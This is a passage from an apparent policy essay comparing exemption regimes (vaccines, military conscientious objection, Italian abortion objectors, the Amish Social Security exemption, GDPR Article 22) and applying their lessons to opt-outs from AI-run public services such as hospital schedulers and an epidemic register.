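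Childs is right that an unvaccinated child can spread measles whatever the reason for the exemption. But genuine medical exemptions are much rarer than religious ones, covering only a few children in every thousand. A child who can't be vaccinated because of chemotherapy depends on everyone else being vaccinated. Exempting her serves the purpose of the law, while each religious exemption at her school increases her risk.

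On 3 December 2026 the Supreme Court refused Childs's emergency request, which Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted. The order was brief and unsigned, as Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026) notes. The Court has not yet decided whether the Constitution entitles him to an exemption, and his son can't go back to school while the lawsuit continues.

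### The case for letting people refuse

Many objectors appeal to bodily integrity. Unlike a tax, a vaccine goes into a person's body and nobody can take it out. Someone can accept a duty to pay for other people's health care and still deny that the state may require a medical procedure for their benefit. This argument is strongest when the person refusing is a competent adult who would gain little from the vaccine. It is weaker for measles, where parents refuse a vaccine that would protect their child.

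Defenders of mandates add that nobody vaccinates a child by force, because the only penalty for refusing is exclusion from school. That may leave a choice to a family that can teach at home, but it comes close to compulsion for a single mother with a full-time job.

Other objectors say the danger is too small to justify a mandate. Eagle Forum, a conservative campaign group, replied to the Colorado study in 2001 that only 1.4 percent of the state's children had the philosophical exemption and more than 98 percent were vaccinated. This was a good argument at those rates, because the formula allows more than twice as many exemptions. The argument fails when 4.2 percent are exempt and coverage is 92.4 percent.

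Parents often seek exemptions mainly for reasons other than conscience. California Healthline's *Easy Vaccine Exemption Laws Boost Outbreaks* cites a study in which 69 percent of parents who sought exemptions were worried about vaccine safety. In Patten's terms, the burden on these parents is real, since they think they are protecting their child, but it would largely disappear if they trusted their doctor. Trust therefore matters a great deal, and enforcement can erode it. Voice of San Diego (2022) reports that investigators demanded pupils' medical records from the city's schools to pursue the doctors, and that at least three families objected. An opinion piece in the California Globe complains that doctors learn the limits only once they are under investigation.

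Some evidence suggests that compulsory vaccination makes people who dislike vaccines more resistant to them. In a 2016 experiment by the psychologists Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm, people made two simulated decisions about vaccination. When the first vaccine was compulsory, participants who already disliked vaccines got angry, and their uptake of the second, voluntary one was 39 percent lower. Simulated decisions are very different from the decisions parents make about their children, however, and vaccination coverage rose in California and New York after those states ended exemptions.

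Both findings could be true, because a mandate can raise uptake of the vaccines it covers and still make opponents less willing to accept voluntary ones, such as a flu jab. The state studies counted vaccinations and exemptions, not whether parents trusted doctors less afterwards. California's experience suggests that many of the people who gave way had been busy or mildly doubtful, while a committed core kept finding other ways to avoid vaccination. A state with coverage well above the threshold would probably do better to copy Michigan and keep a full ban for when coverage is close to it.

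### Which AI decisions have a threshold

Some collective decisions made by AI systems would work like vaccination, but many would not, as the examples so far show.

| Decision | What opting out does to other people |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's tone | nothing |
| Nurses' shares of a tiring procedure | each exemption adds to colleagues' work |
| A human nurse in an AI-run emergency department | the first request costs about £350,000 a year, and the next few hundred add little |
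| A register that warns of epidemics | very little at first, then the warning fails |
| A ban on helping anyone make a pathogen | the first exemption could be catastrophic |

Of these cases, only the register resembles measles vaccination, because it can cope with a few people missing but not with many. Systems that look for fraud or coordinate traffic might have the same limit. Measles outbreaks don't justify refusing objectors a human nurse, since the nurse costs less per person as more people object. It would be equally wrong to relax the ban on pathogens because early vaccine exemptions were harmless.

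Epidemiologists can estimate R0 from past outbreaks, but a new AI system has no such history, so any threshold has to be found by testing. The region could delete random records from a copy of its register and see when the warnings start to fail. It should then delete the records of whole villages, because 3,000 missing people could hide an epidemic if they live together, but not if they are scattered. Someone other than the company that runs the system should repeat the test, because the company would benefit from a finding that it needs everyone's records.

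If more people want to opt out than the system can absorb, the region also has to choose among them. People with a medical or safety reason should probably come first. A lottery among the rest would avoid judging anyone's sincerity, and the region could give this year's losers better odds next year. Better odds later would help someone on a register, because the region can still delete her record, but they wouldn't help someone who has already been vaccinated.

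## Exemptions from military service, medical duties, taxes and automated decisions

South Korea and Italy both excuse people from a duty on grounds of conscience, but they ask for very different things in return. Men who refuse military service in South Korea must work in a prison for three years. In Italy, a gynaecologist who refuses to perform abortions only has to sign a declaration.

The United States excuses the Amish from Social Security taxes, and European Union law lets people refuse some decisions made entirely by computer. For each of these exemptions, we can ask who may claim it, what proof they need, what they must do instead, how many people claim it, who bears the burden, and how claimants or the authorities abuse it. Someone else can usually take these objectors' place, which isn't true of a missed vaccination, so governments have had more freedom to choose the terms of these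 exemptions.

### Which objections to war count

American law in the 1960s excused a man from fighting if his "religious training and belief" made him oppose all war. Congress defined this as belief in a Supreme Being and excluded a "merely personal moral code". Daniel Seeger told his draft board that he preferred to leave the question of God open but believed in goodness for its own sake. The Supreme Court sided with him in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), asking whether a sincere belief held the same place in a man's life as God holds in a believer's. Five years later, in *Welsh v. United States*, it sided with a man who had crossed out the words about religious training on his form.

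The atheist nurse who shares the religious community's view of AI medicine would have a strong claim under this test. But officials have to judge how deeply a stranger holds his convictions, a drawback that worried Brian Leiter.

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption from military service to men who objected only to a particular war. Guy Gillette would have fought to defend his country but thought the Vietnam War unjust. Louis Negre, a Catholic, believed his church's teaching on just wars forbade him to take part in that one. The Court ruled against both by eight votes to one, because the law exempted only men opposed to "war in any form". Justice Thurgood Marshall added that objections to a particular war are hard to separate from political disagreement and may change with events. He also feared that draft boards would favour men who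 could argue well.

A man who objects only to wars he has carefully judged unjust gets less protection than one who rejects all wars. This seems unfair, but a pacifist's objection exists before anyone knows which war he will have to fight, and few people share it. If objecting to one war were enough, a large share of the men needed for an unpopular war could be excused.

An AI system would face the same choice. The 3,000 residents who think that only humans may make life-and-death decisions resemble pacifists. A resident who accepts the AI health service but objects to its latest decision on cancer drugs is more like Gillette. If the region excused him as well, anyone could opt out after losing a vote.

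The European Court of Human Rights later recognized a right to refuse military service, in *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011). Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to serve in the Armenian army in 2001 and offered to do civilian work instead. Armenia had no civilian service, and its courts sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The European Court ruled for him by 16 votes to 1. Nearly every other member of the Council of Europe already offered an alternative to military service, which made it hard for Armenia to argue that jailing him was necessary.

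Armenia had by then introduced a civilian service, but it lasted 42 months, compared with 24 in the army, and the military helped supervise it. The same court found in *Adyan and Others v. Armenia* (2017) that this was still inadequate.

### When a substitute duty becomes a punishment

*Fairness or Failure?* (Hwang, 2024) reports that South Korea had jailed about 19,000 conscientious objectors by 2017, mostly for 18 months each. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state had to offer an alternative to military service. The only alternative, available since 2020, is to live and work in a prison for 36 months, while soldiers serve 18 to 21.

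An objector also has to convince a government commission by submitting statements from three people close to him, detailed school records and an account of how his conscience developed. Hwang points out that this is difficult for a man whose family wants him to join the army, because they are the people who can vouch for him. The process also favours people whose convictions have never changed. However, the state does recognise secular objections. The Korea Times (2021) reported the Supreme Court's first acquittal of an objector who was not a Jehovah's Witness, a man who described himself as a "queer feminist".

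The government's main reason for the long term of alternative service was fairness to soldiers. It feared that an easy alternative would demoralise them and tempt other conscripts to choose it. That is a real concern in a country facing North Korea. Some substitute burden makes sense because it deters people from pretending to object, as some nurses do in the earlier model, but that leaves open how heavy the burden should be.

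One reason to make civilian service longer is to make it as burdensome as military service. An objector who worked ordinary hours in a care home and slept at home would have an easier life than a soldier, and a few extra months might make up for that. West Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar argument in 1985, when it accepted 20 months of civilian service against 15 in the army, partly because the army could recall its men for exercises. South Korean objectors live in barracks, as soldiers do. They avoid weapons training and some danger, but that doesn't seem enough to justify another 15 to 18 months.

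The other reason is deterrence, which justifies only as much extra burden as it takes to put off pretenders. If the state imposes more than the two reasons justify, it is punishing people for their beliefs. International bodies have set roughly this limit. The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a Council of Europe treaty, allows alternative service to last at most one and a half times as long as military service, or 27 months where soldiers serve 18. In *Foin v. France* (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee rejected France's argument that it had to make objectors serve twice as long to test whether they were sincere.

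South Korea's Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the scheme by five votes to four on 30 May 2024, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules 36-Month Residential Correctional Service as 'Alternative Service' Constitutional*. The dissenting judges called the service "another form of punishment", as quoted in Jehovah's Witnesses' *Imprisoned for Their Faith*.

That July, a court sentenced Woo-jin Byeon to 18 months in prison for refusing the alternative service, though he had offered to do a non-punitive version. Eighteen months was also the usual sentence before the alternative existed, as Amnesty International's *Alternative to military service is new punishment for conscientious objectors* (2020) points out. The alternative service therefore lasts twice as long as the punishment for refusing it. A month in a cell is worse than a month working in a prison kitchen,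 and a convict leaves with a criminal record, but a fair alternative should not be so long that a reasonable person would consider prison instead.

South Korea could test how much deterrence it needs by cutting its three-year term of alternative service to 27 months and counting applications. If they barely rose, the last nine months had mostly been hurting sincere objectors. OpenGlobalRights' *Supreme Court breaks new ground around conscientious objection in South Korea* puts the number of objectors at about 600 a year when the courts changed course. Even three times as many would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 200,000 conscripts the army takes in each year. The government could also drop much of the paperwork, because three years of service in a prison should deter anyone who merely finds the army inconvenient.

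### An exemption that costs almost nothing

Germany's constitution protects people from having to fight against their conscience and says that substitute service may not last longer than military service. An applicant submits a CV and a written explanation of his reasons. In 1977 West Germany dropped the requirement to explain and let conscripts choose civilian service just by notifying the authorities, which people called objection by postcard. Applications jumped, and the Constitutional Court struck down the law the following year.

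Germany suspended conscription in 2011, so objectors today have no substitute service to do. Yet applications for objector status have risen sharply, according to figures in taz's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026).

| Period | Applications to refuse armed service |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,249 |
| 2025 | 3,879 |
| January to June 2026 | 5,862 |
| July to September 2026 | 9,115 |
| October 2026 | about 1,900 |

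Experts mainly blame the threat from Russia for the rise in the number of conscientious objectors. Gepp (2026), in *Steiler Anstieg bei Zahl der Kriegsdienstverweigerer*, also links the rise to the start of registration for possible military service, under a law in force since January.

We can't tell from these numbers how many Germans have recently become pacifists. Applying now takes an afternoon of writing and excuses the applicant from a duty he may never have. Some applicants presumably have long-standing objections and saw no reason to file them while conscription seemed unlikely to return, whereas others are applying as a precaution. We would learn more if conscription returned and objectors had to do a year of civilian service.

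The rise in objectors has not stopped the Bundeswehr from growing. Militarnyi's *The Bundeswehr Grows Despite Record Numbers of Service Refusals* (2026) put the forces at about 186,700 in July, their highest strength in roughly 13 years. Tageblatt's *Deutlich mehr Kriegsdienstverweigerer seit neuem Wehrdienstgesetz* (2026) reports that many more people had applied to join up than to refuse. More people are also withdrawing old objections, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026). Letting people withdraw an objection helps the state as well as the objectors, since some convictions change when a war comes closer.

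### Italian gynaecologists who refuse abortions

Law 194, which legalised abortion in Italy in 1978, lets health workers opt out of performing abortions by declaring that they object to them. Nobody examines their reasons, and they don't have to do other work in exchange. They must still care for a woman before and after the procedure, and they can't refuse to take part if her life is in immediate danger.

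In 2023, 57.1 percent of the country's gynaecologists, or roughly 2,500 doctors, had made this declaration, according to Ministero della Salute's *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (2026), the health ministry's latest report to parliament. The shares were 35.1 percent for anaesthetists and 30.9 percent for non-medical staff.

The national figure does not show the large differences between regions. The regional shares of objectors in the table come from *Numeri stabili ma trend in movimento* (2026), an article in Gyneco AOGOI, the magazine of the Italian hospital gynaecologists' association. The other columns come from the ministry.

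| | Gynaecologists who object | Hospitals with a maternity or gynaecology ward that perform abortions | Weekly abortions per non-objecting gynaecologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molise | 91.7% | 33% | 5.9 |
| Sicily | 78.6% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Puglia | 73.0% | 67% | 1.5 |
| Campania | 71.4% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Italy | 57.1% | 61% | 0.8 |

The ministry argues that any problems with access probably come from how regions organise the service, not from the number of objectors. The table gives this some support. Puglia and Campania have almost the same share of objectors, but two-thirds of the hospitals in Puglia offer abortions, compared with about a quarter in Campania. Waiting times also fit the ministry's view. Nationally, 80.4 percent of women had the abortion within 14 days of getting the required certificate, up from 59.6 percent in 2011. In Molise, which has the highest share of objectors in the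 table, the figure was 91.5 percent.

But these waiting times cover only women who had an abortion in Italy, and they start when the woman gets her certificate. They leave out the time spent finding a doctor to sign it, as well as women who went abroad or gave up. Molise has a single hospital that performs abortions. Its figures are consistent with eleven of twelve gynaecologists objecting and the twelfth performing about 260 abortions a year. Such a service can be quick, but only while that doctor is at work. The ministry itself says that the numbers of women leaving Basilicata, Molise and Umbria for an abortion deserve attention.

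In decisions published in 2014 and 2016, the European Committee of Social Rights found that Italy had failed to guarantee access to abortion. The later decision also found that doctors who performed abortions were disadvantaged at work. Both decisions are now old, and these doctors' average workload has roughly halved since 2014, partly because Italian women have fewer abortions.

### Is it always conscience?

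Blitz Quotidiano reports that the share of gynaecologists who objected rose from 58.7 percent in 2005 to 70.5 percent in 2007. The share was 67 percent in 2019 and 64.6 percent in 2020, according to Gyneco AOGOI (2022), and had fallen to 57.1 percent by 2023. Conscience alone can't easily explain these changes, because deep moral convictions don't usually change that fast across a whole profession, though retirements and changes in how regions count objectors may account for part of them.

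Objection rates also vary by region. AOGOI reports that in 2022 only 25 percent objected in Valle d'Aosta and 31.8 percent in Trento, compared with 90.9 percent in Molise. Religious belief varies across Italy, but probably not by that much among doctors. A young gynaecologist whose head of department objects may find it wise to object too. If nearly all her colleagues object, she also knows that she would do little except abortions if she didn't.

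The recent fall coincided with a shift from operations to pills, which accounted for 35.1 percent of abortions in 2020 and 59.4 percent in 2023. A doctor who objected mainly because she disliked the operation or the extra hours has less reason to object when most patients take pills. But a sincere objector might also feel less involved in prescribing a pill than in operating, so the timing doesn't prove that the earlier objectors were pretending.

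Some reluctance never appears in the objection figures. The ministry found that 196 gynaecologists, about a tenth of those who had not objected, worked in hospitals that offered abortions but performed none themselves. Some may have been busy with other duties.

Catholic gynaecologists reject the suggestion that they object for convenience. In a statement reported by La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, a Catholic news site, their association says that an abortion ends the life of a second human being and so shouldn't be treated as an ordinary medical act. It adds that the ministry's own figures don't support the claim that objectors keep women from getting abortions. A doctor who believes that abortion ends a human life has about as strong a reason to refuse as a person can have. She is no less sincere because a colleague signs the same form to avoid a dull shift, and investigating everyone's motives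 would probably hurt her more than him.

Italy could ask doctors who object to performing abortions to take on other work that relieves their colleagues, such as extra night shifts on the maternity ward. Performing abortions might then do less damage to a doctor's career, since objecting would no longer be the easier option.

### Keeping the service open

Article 9 of Law 194 gives patients their best protection by making hospitals responsible for providing abortions however many of their staff object. The region must make sure they do, if necessary by moving staff between hospitals. In 2023, eleven facilities whose own gynaecologists all objected performed abortions by bringing in doctors from elsewhere.

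This arrangement separates the doctor's right to refuse from the patient's right to treatment. Neither the patient nor the objecting doctor has to find someone willing to provide it. The number of hospitals in Campania without a service suggests that the arrangement fails when nobody enforces it. Regions can also reduce the number of doctors they need by offering abortions in outpatient clinics. In Tuscany, 61 percent of abortions took place in these clinics, while three regions offered none there.

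The hospital's AI scheduler should be responsible for arranging cover. If four of the five nurses on a ward object to a procedure, the scheduler can already flag that the fifth will have to do all of that work, and prompt the hospital to recruit or borrow someone before she burns out or decides to object as well.

### Giving up the pension along with the tax

In 1961, American tax officers seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, because he refused to pay Social Security tax. The public sympathised with the farmer, and in 1965 Congress created an exemption, now section 1402(g) of the tax code. A self-employed person can claim it on these conditions:

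- She belongs to a recognised religious sect and follows its teachings, which make her conscientiously opposed to accepting insurance for death, disability, old age or medical care, whether public or private.
- She gives up all Social Security and Medicare benefits.
- The sect has for a substantial time provided a reasonable living for members who can't support themselves.
- The sect has existed continuously since the end of 1950.

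In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to employees when they and their employer both qualify. This change covers people like Edwin Lee, the carpenter who lost his case in 1982.

An Amish farmer who earns $50,000 a year and takes the exemption saves about $7,100 in tax, but he gets no state pension, disability payments or Medicare. This is an unusually fitting substitute burden because a sincere objector doesn't want those benefits, while most people who merely dislike paying tax are counting on them.

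Having to give up benefits wouldn't deter everyone from claiming the exemption. A healthy 25-year-old with a high salary might trade a distant pension for $7,100 a year to invest. High earners would have the most reason to leave, because Social Security pays them less for each dollar they put in. If many of them left, the scheme would lose the people who subsidise everyone else. The conditions on the sect prevent this. A newly founded church doesn't qualify, and anyone who joined the Amish to save on tax would have to live by their rules, which include not owning a car.

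The sect's care for its elderly also protects taxpayers. A man who gives up his pension and is destitute at 75 will probably need public support, even though he signed away his benefits. This is much less likely in an Amish community that has looked after its elderly for generations. North America has about 400,000 Amish, including children, so the loss of revenue would be small even if they all kept their benefits.

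These conditions exclude people whose beliefs are just as sincere. In *Droz v. Commissioner* (1995), a federal appeals court refused the exemption to a man who had religious objections to Social Security but belonged to no qualifying sect. Someone who opts out of Social Security without a sect to support him may need public support in old age. Seeger could refuse to fight without belonging to a church, but his exemption didn't create that risk. The state could still exempt people like Droz if they showed that they had enough savings to live on, though that would give the rich an exemption the poor couldn't get.

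The exemption can also make it harder to leave the group. A woman who leaves the Amish at 58 has to start paying Social Security tax, and she normally needs ten years of covered work to earn a pension. If she spent her life in an exempt community, she may have no covered work on record. This is a financial version of Susan Moller Okin's problem, because the woman is free to leave but would be poor if she did. Congress could let people who leave buy credit for some of the missing years.

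The region could offer the 3,000 a similar deal, excusing them from paying for the AI health service if they gave up using it and ran a fund for their own doctors. The deal would be hard to enforce if a baby arrived at the emergency department with meningitis and only the AI could assess her quickly. It would be wrong to turn her away because her parents had opted out, so the region should treat her and bill the community's fund.

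### Refusing a computer's decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, is the closest thing to a legal opt-out from AI. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her to a similar degree. This covers a refused loan but not a film recommendation. She doesn't have to give a reason or do anything in return.

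The three exceptions are when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with her, when EU or national law authorises it, and when she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still explain her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Laws that authorise automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

Companies can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person formally approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA and the bank could each hold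 the other responsible, and neither would owe the applicant anything under the article.

A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. Someone who doesn't know why she was refused can hardly contest the decision.

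Lawmakers have since moved to loosen the rules on automated decisions. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The new Article 22 would make clear that a company can automate a decision for a contract even if a human could have made it.

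EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states were still discussing a compromise text in February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026).

Nobody publishes a count of how many people use Article 22, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their role was hardly more than symbolic. Drivers whose income depends on an app have a strong reason to sue, but someone refused a €10 phone contract usually doesn't, so a small number of cases wouldn't mean that most people are content.

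### The method or the outcome

Article 22 lets people reject the way an organisation reached a decision, but not the decision itself. A human can look at the same loan application, apply the same rules and refuse it again. Human review still helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake or whose situation the software didn't allow for.

The right's value to a dissenter depends on what she objects to. The 3,000 object to the method, so they want a human decision. But the region could pass a law authorising the AI, and the community would then have to rely on that law's safeguards. The SCHUFA case suggests that having a doctor who nearly always signs what the AI recommends wouldn't satisfy the article.

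A human reviewer doesn't help a group that accepts automated decisions but thinks the region's priorities give too little weight to the elderly. An 85-year-old still doesn't get the bed if a human applies the same priorities. People who lose because of the system's values need an exemption from the rule or more influence over it.

### What keeps claims few and costs contained

| | War (South Korea) | Abortion (Italy) | Social Security (US) | Automated decisions (EU) |
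|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may claim | conscripts with a deep conviction | health workers | members of long-established sects | anyone seriously affected |
| Proof | statements, school records, a commission | a declaration | membership of the sect | that no human really decided |
| What they do instead | 36 months of prison work | nothing | give up pension and Medicare | nothing |
| Claims | about 600 objectors a year before the scheme | 57.1% of gynaecologists | a small minority, mainly Amish | no official count |
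| Who bears most of the cost | the objector | colleagues and some patients | the claimant and the sect | the organisation |
| Main abuse | a term long enough to punish | objecting for convenience | little, but leaving the sect is costly | human reviewers in name only |

The number of claims seems to depend on how much a person gains from an exemption compared with what she gives up. The Italian declaration and the German application require very little, and many people have made them. Invoking Article 22 is also easy, but it only gets a person a second look, so there is little point in pretending to object. The Amish exemption saves people real money, but they give up something of similar value. Objectors in South Korea give up far more than they gain, which also keeps numbers down, but the burden falls mostly on sincere people. A low number of claims is therefore a poor measure of success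 on its own.

The burden on others stays limited when the law makes someone other than the nearest colleague responsible for covering the gap. The Amish church supports its own elderly, and Italian law gives the duty to hospitals and regions, but Groff's fellow mail carriers had no such protection. Whoever is responsible also needs the means to do the job, and somebody has to check that they do it.

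It also helps to define the objection before anyone knows who will benefit. In the United States, conscientious objectors must oppose all wars, and a religious sect must have existed since 1950 for its members to qualify for the Social Security tax exemption. But strict definitions exclude people who object alone, and a long-history test like the one in *Yoder* excludes anyone who objects to a new technology. An AI developer should therefore rely more on what objectors give up and less on how old their beliefs are.

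Governments and companies need limits as much as claimants do. Legislators who resent conscientious objectors can make civilian service so long that hardly anyone chooses it, and a company can claim to provide human review while one employee approves 500 automated decisions a day. Outside bodies have restrained both by capping the length of civilian service and examining what the human reviewer actually did. The people who grant exemptions also need oversight, because some doctors in California sold medical exemptions from vaccines.

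This evidence comes from a few very different systems. The Italian figure is a share of one profession, the German one is a count of applications, and nobody knows the number for Article 22. The burdens range from risking death in military service to waiting for a loan officer. South Korea and Germany differ both in their terms and in how likely a young man is to have to serve, so we can't say how much of the gap in applications the terms explain. Comparisons within one country have a similar problem, because changes such as the German postcards or the Italian pills came at the same time as others.

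A company that runs AI schedulers in fifty hospitals could get better evidence than any of these states has. It could ask objecting nurses to work one extra night shift a month in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and two in the rest. It could then compare how many nurses object and how much work falls on their colleagues. Some nurses would get worse terms than others for a few months, so the hospitals should keep both options mild and tell everyone about the trial beforehand.
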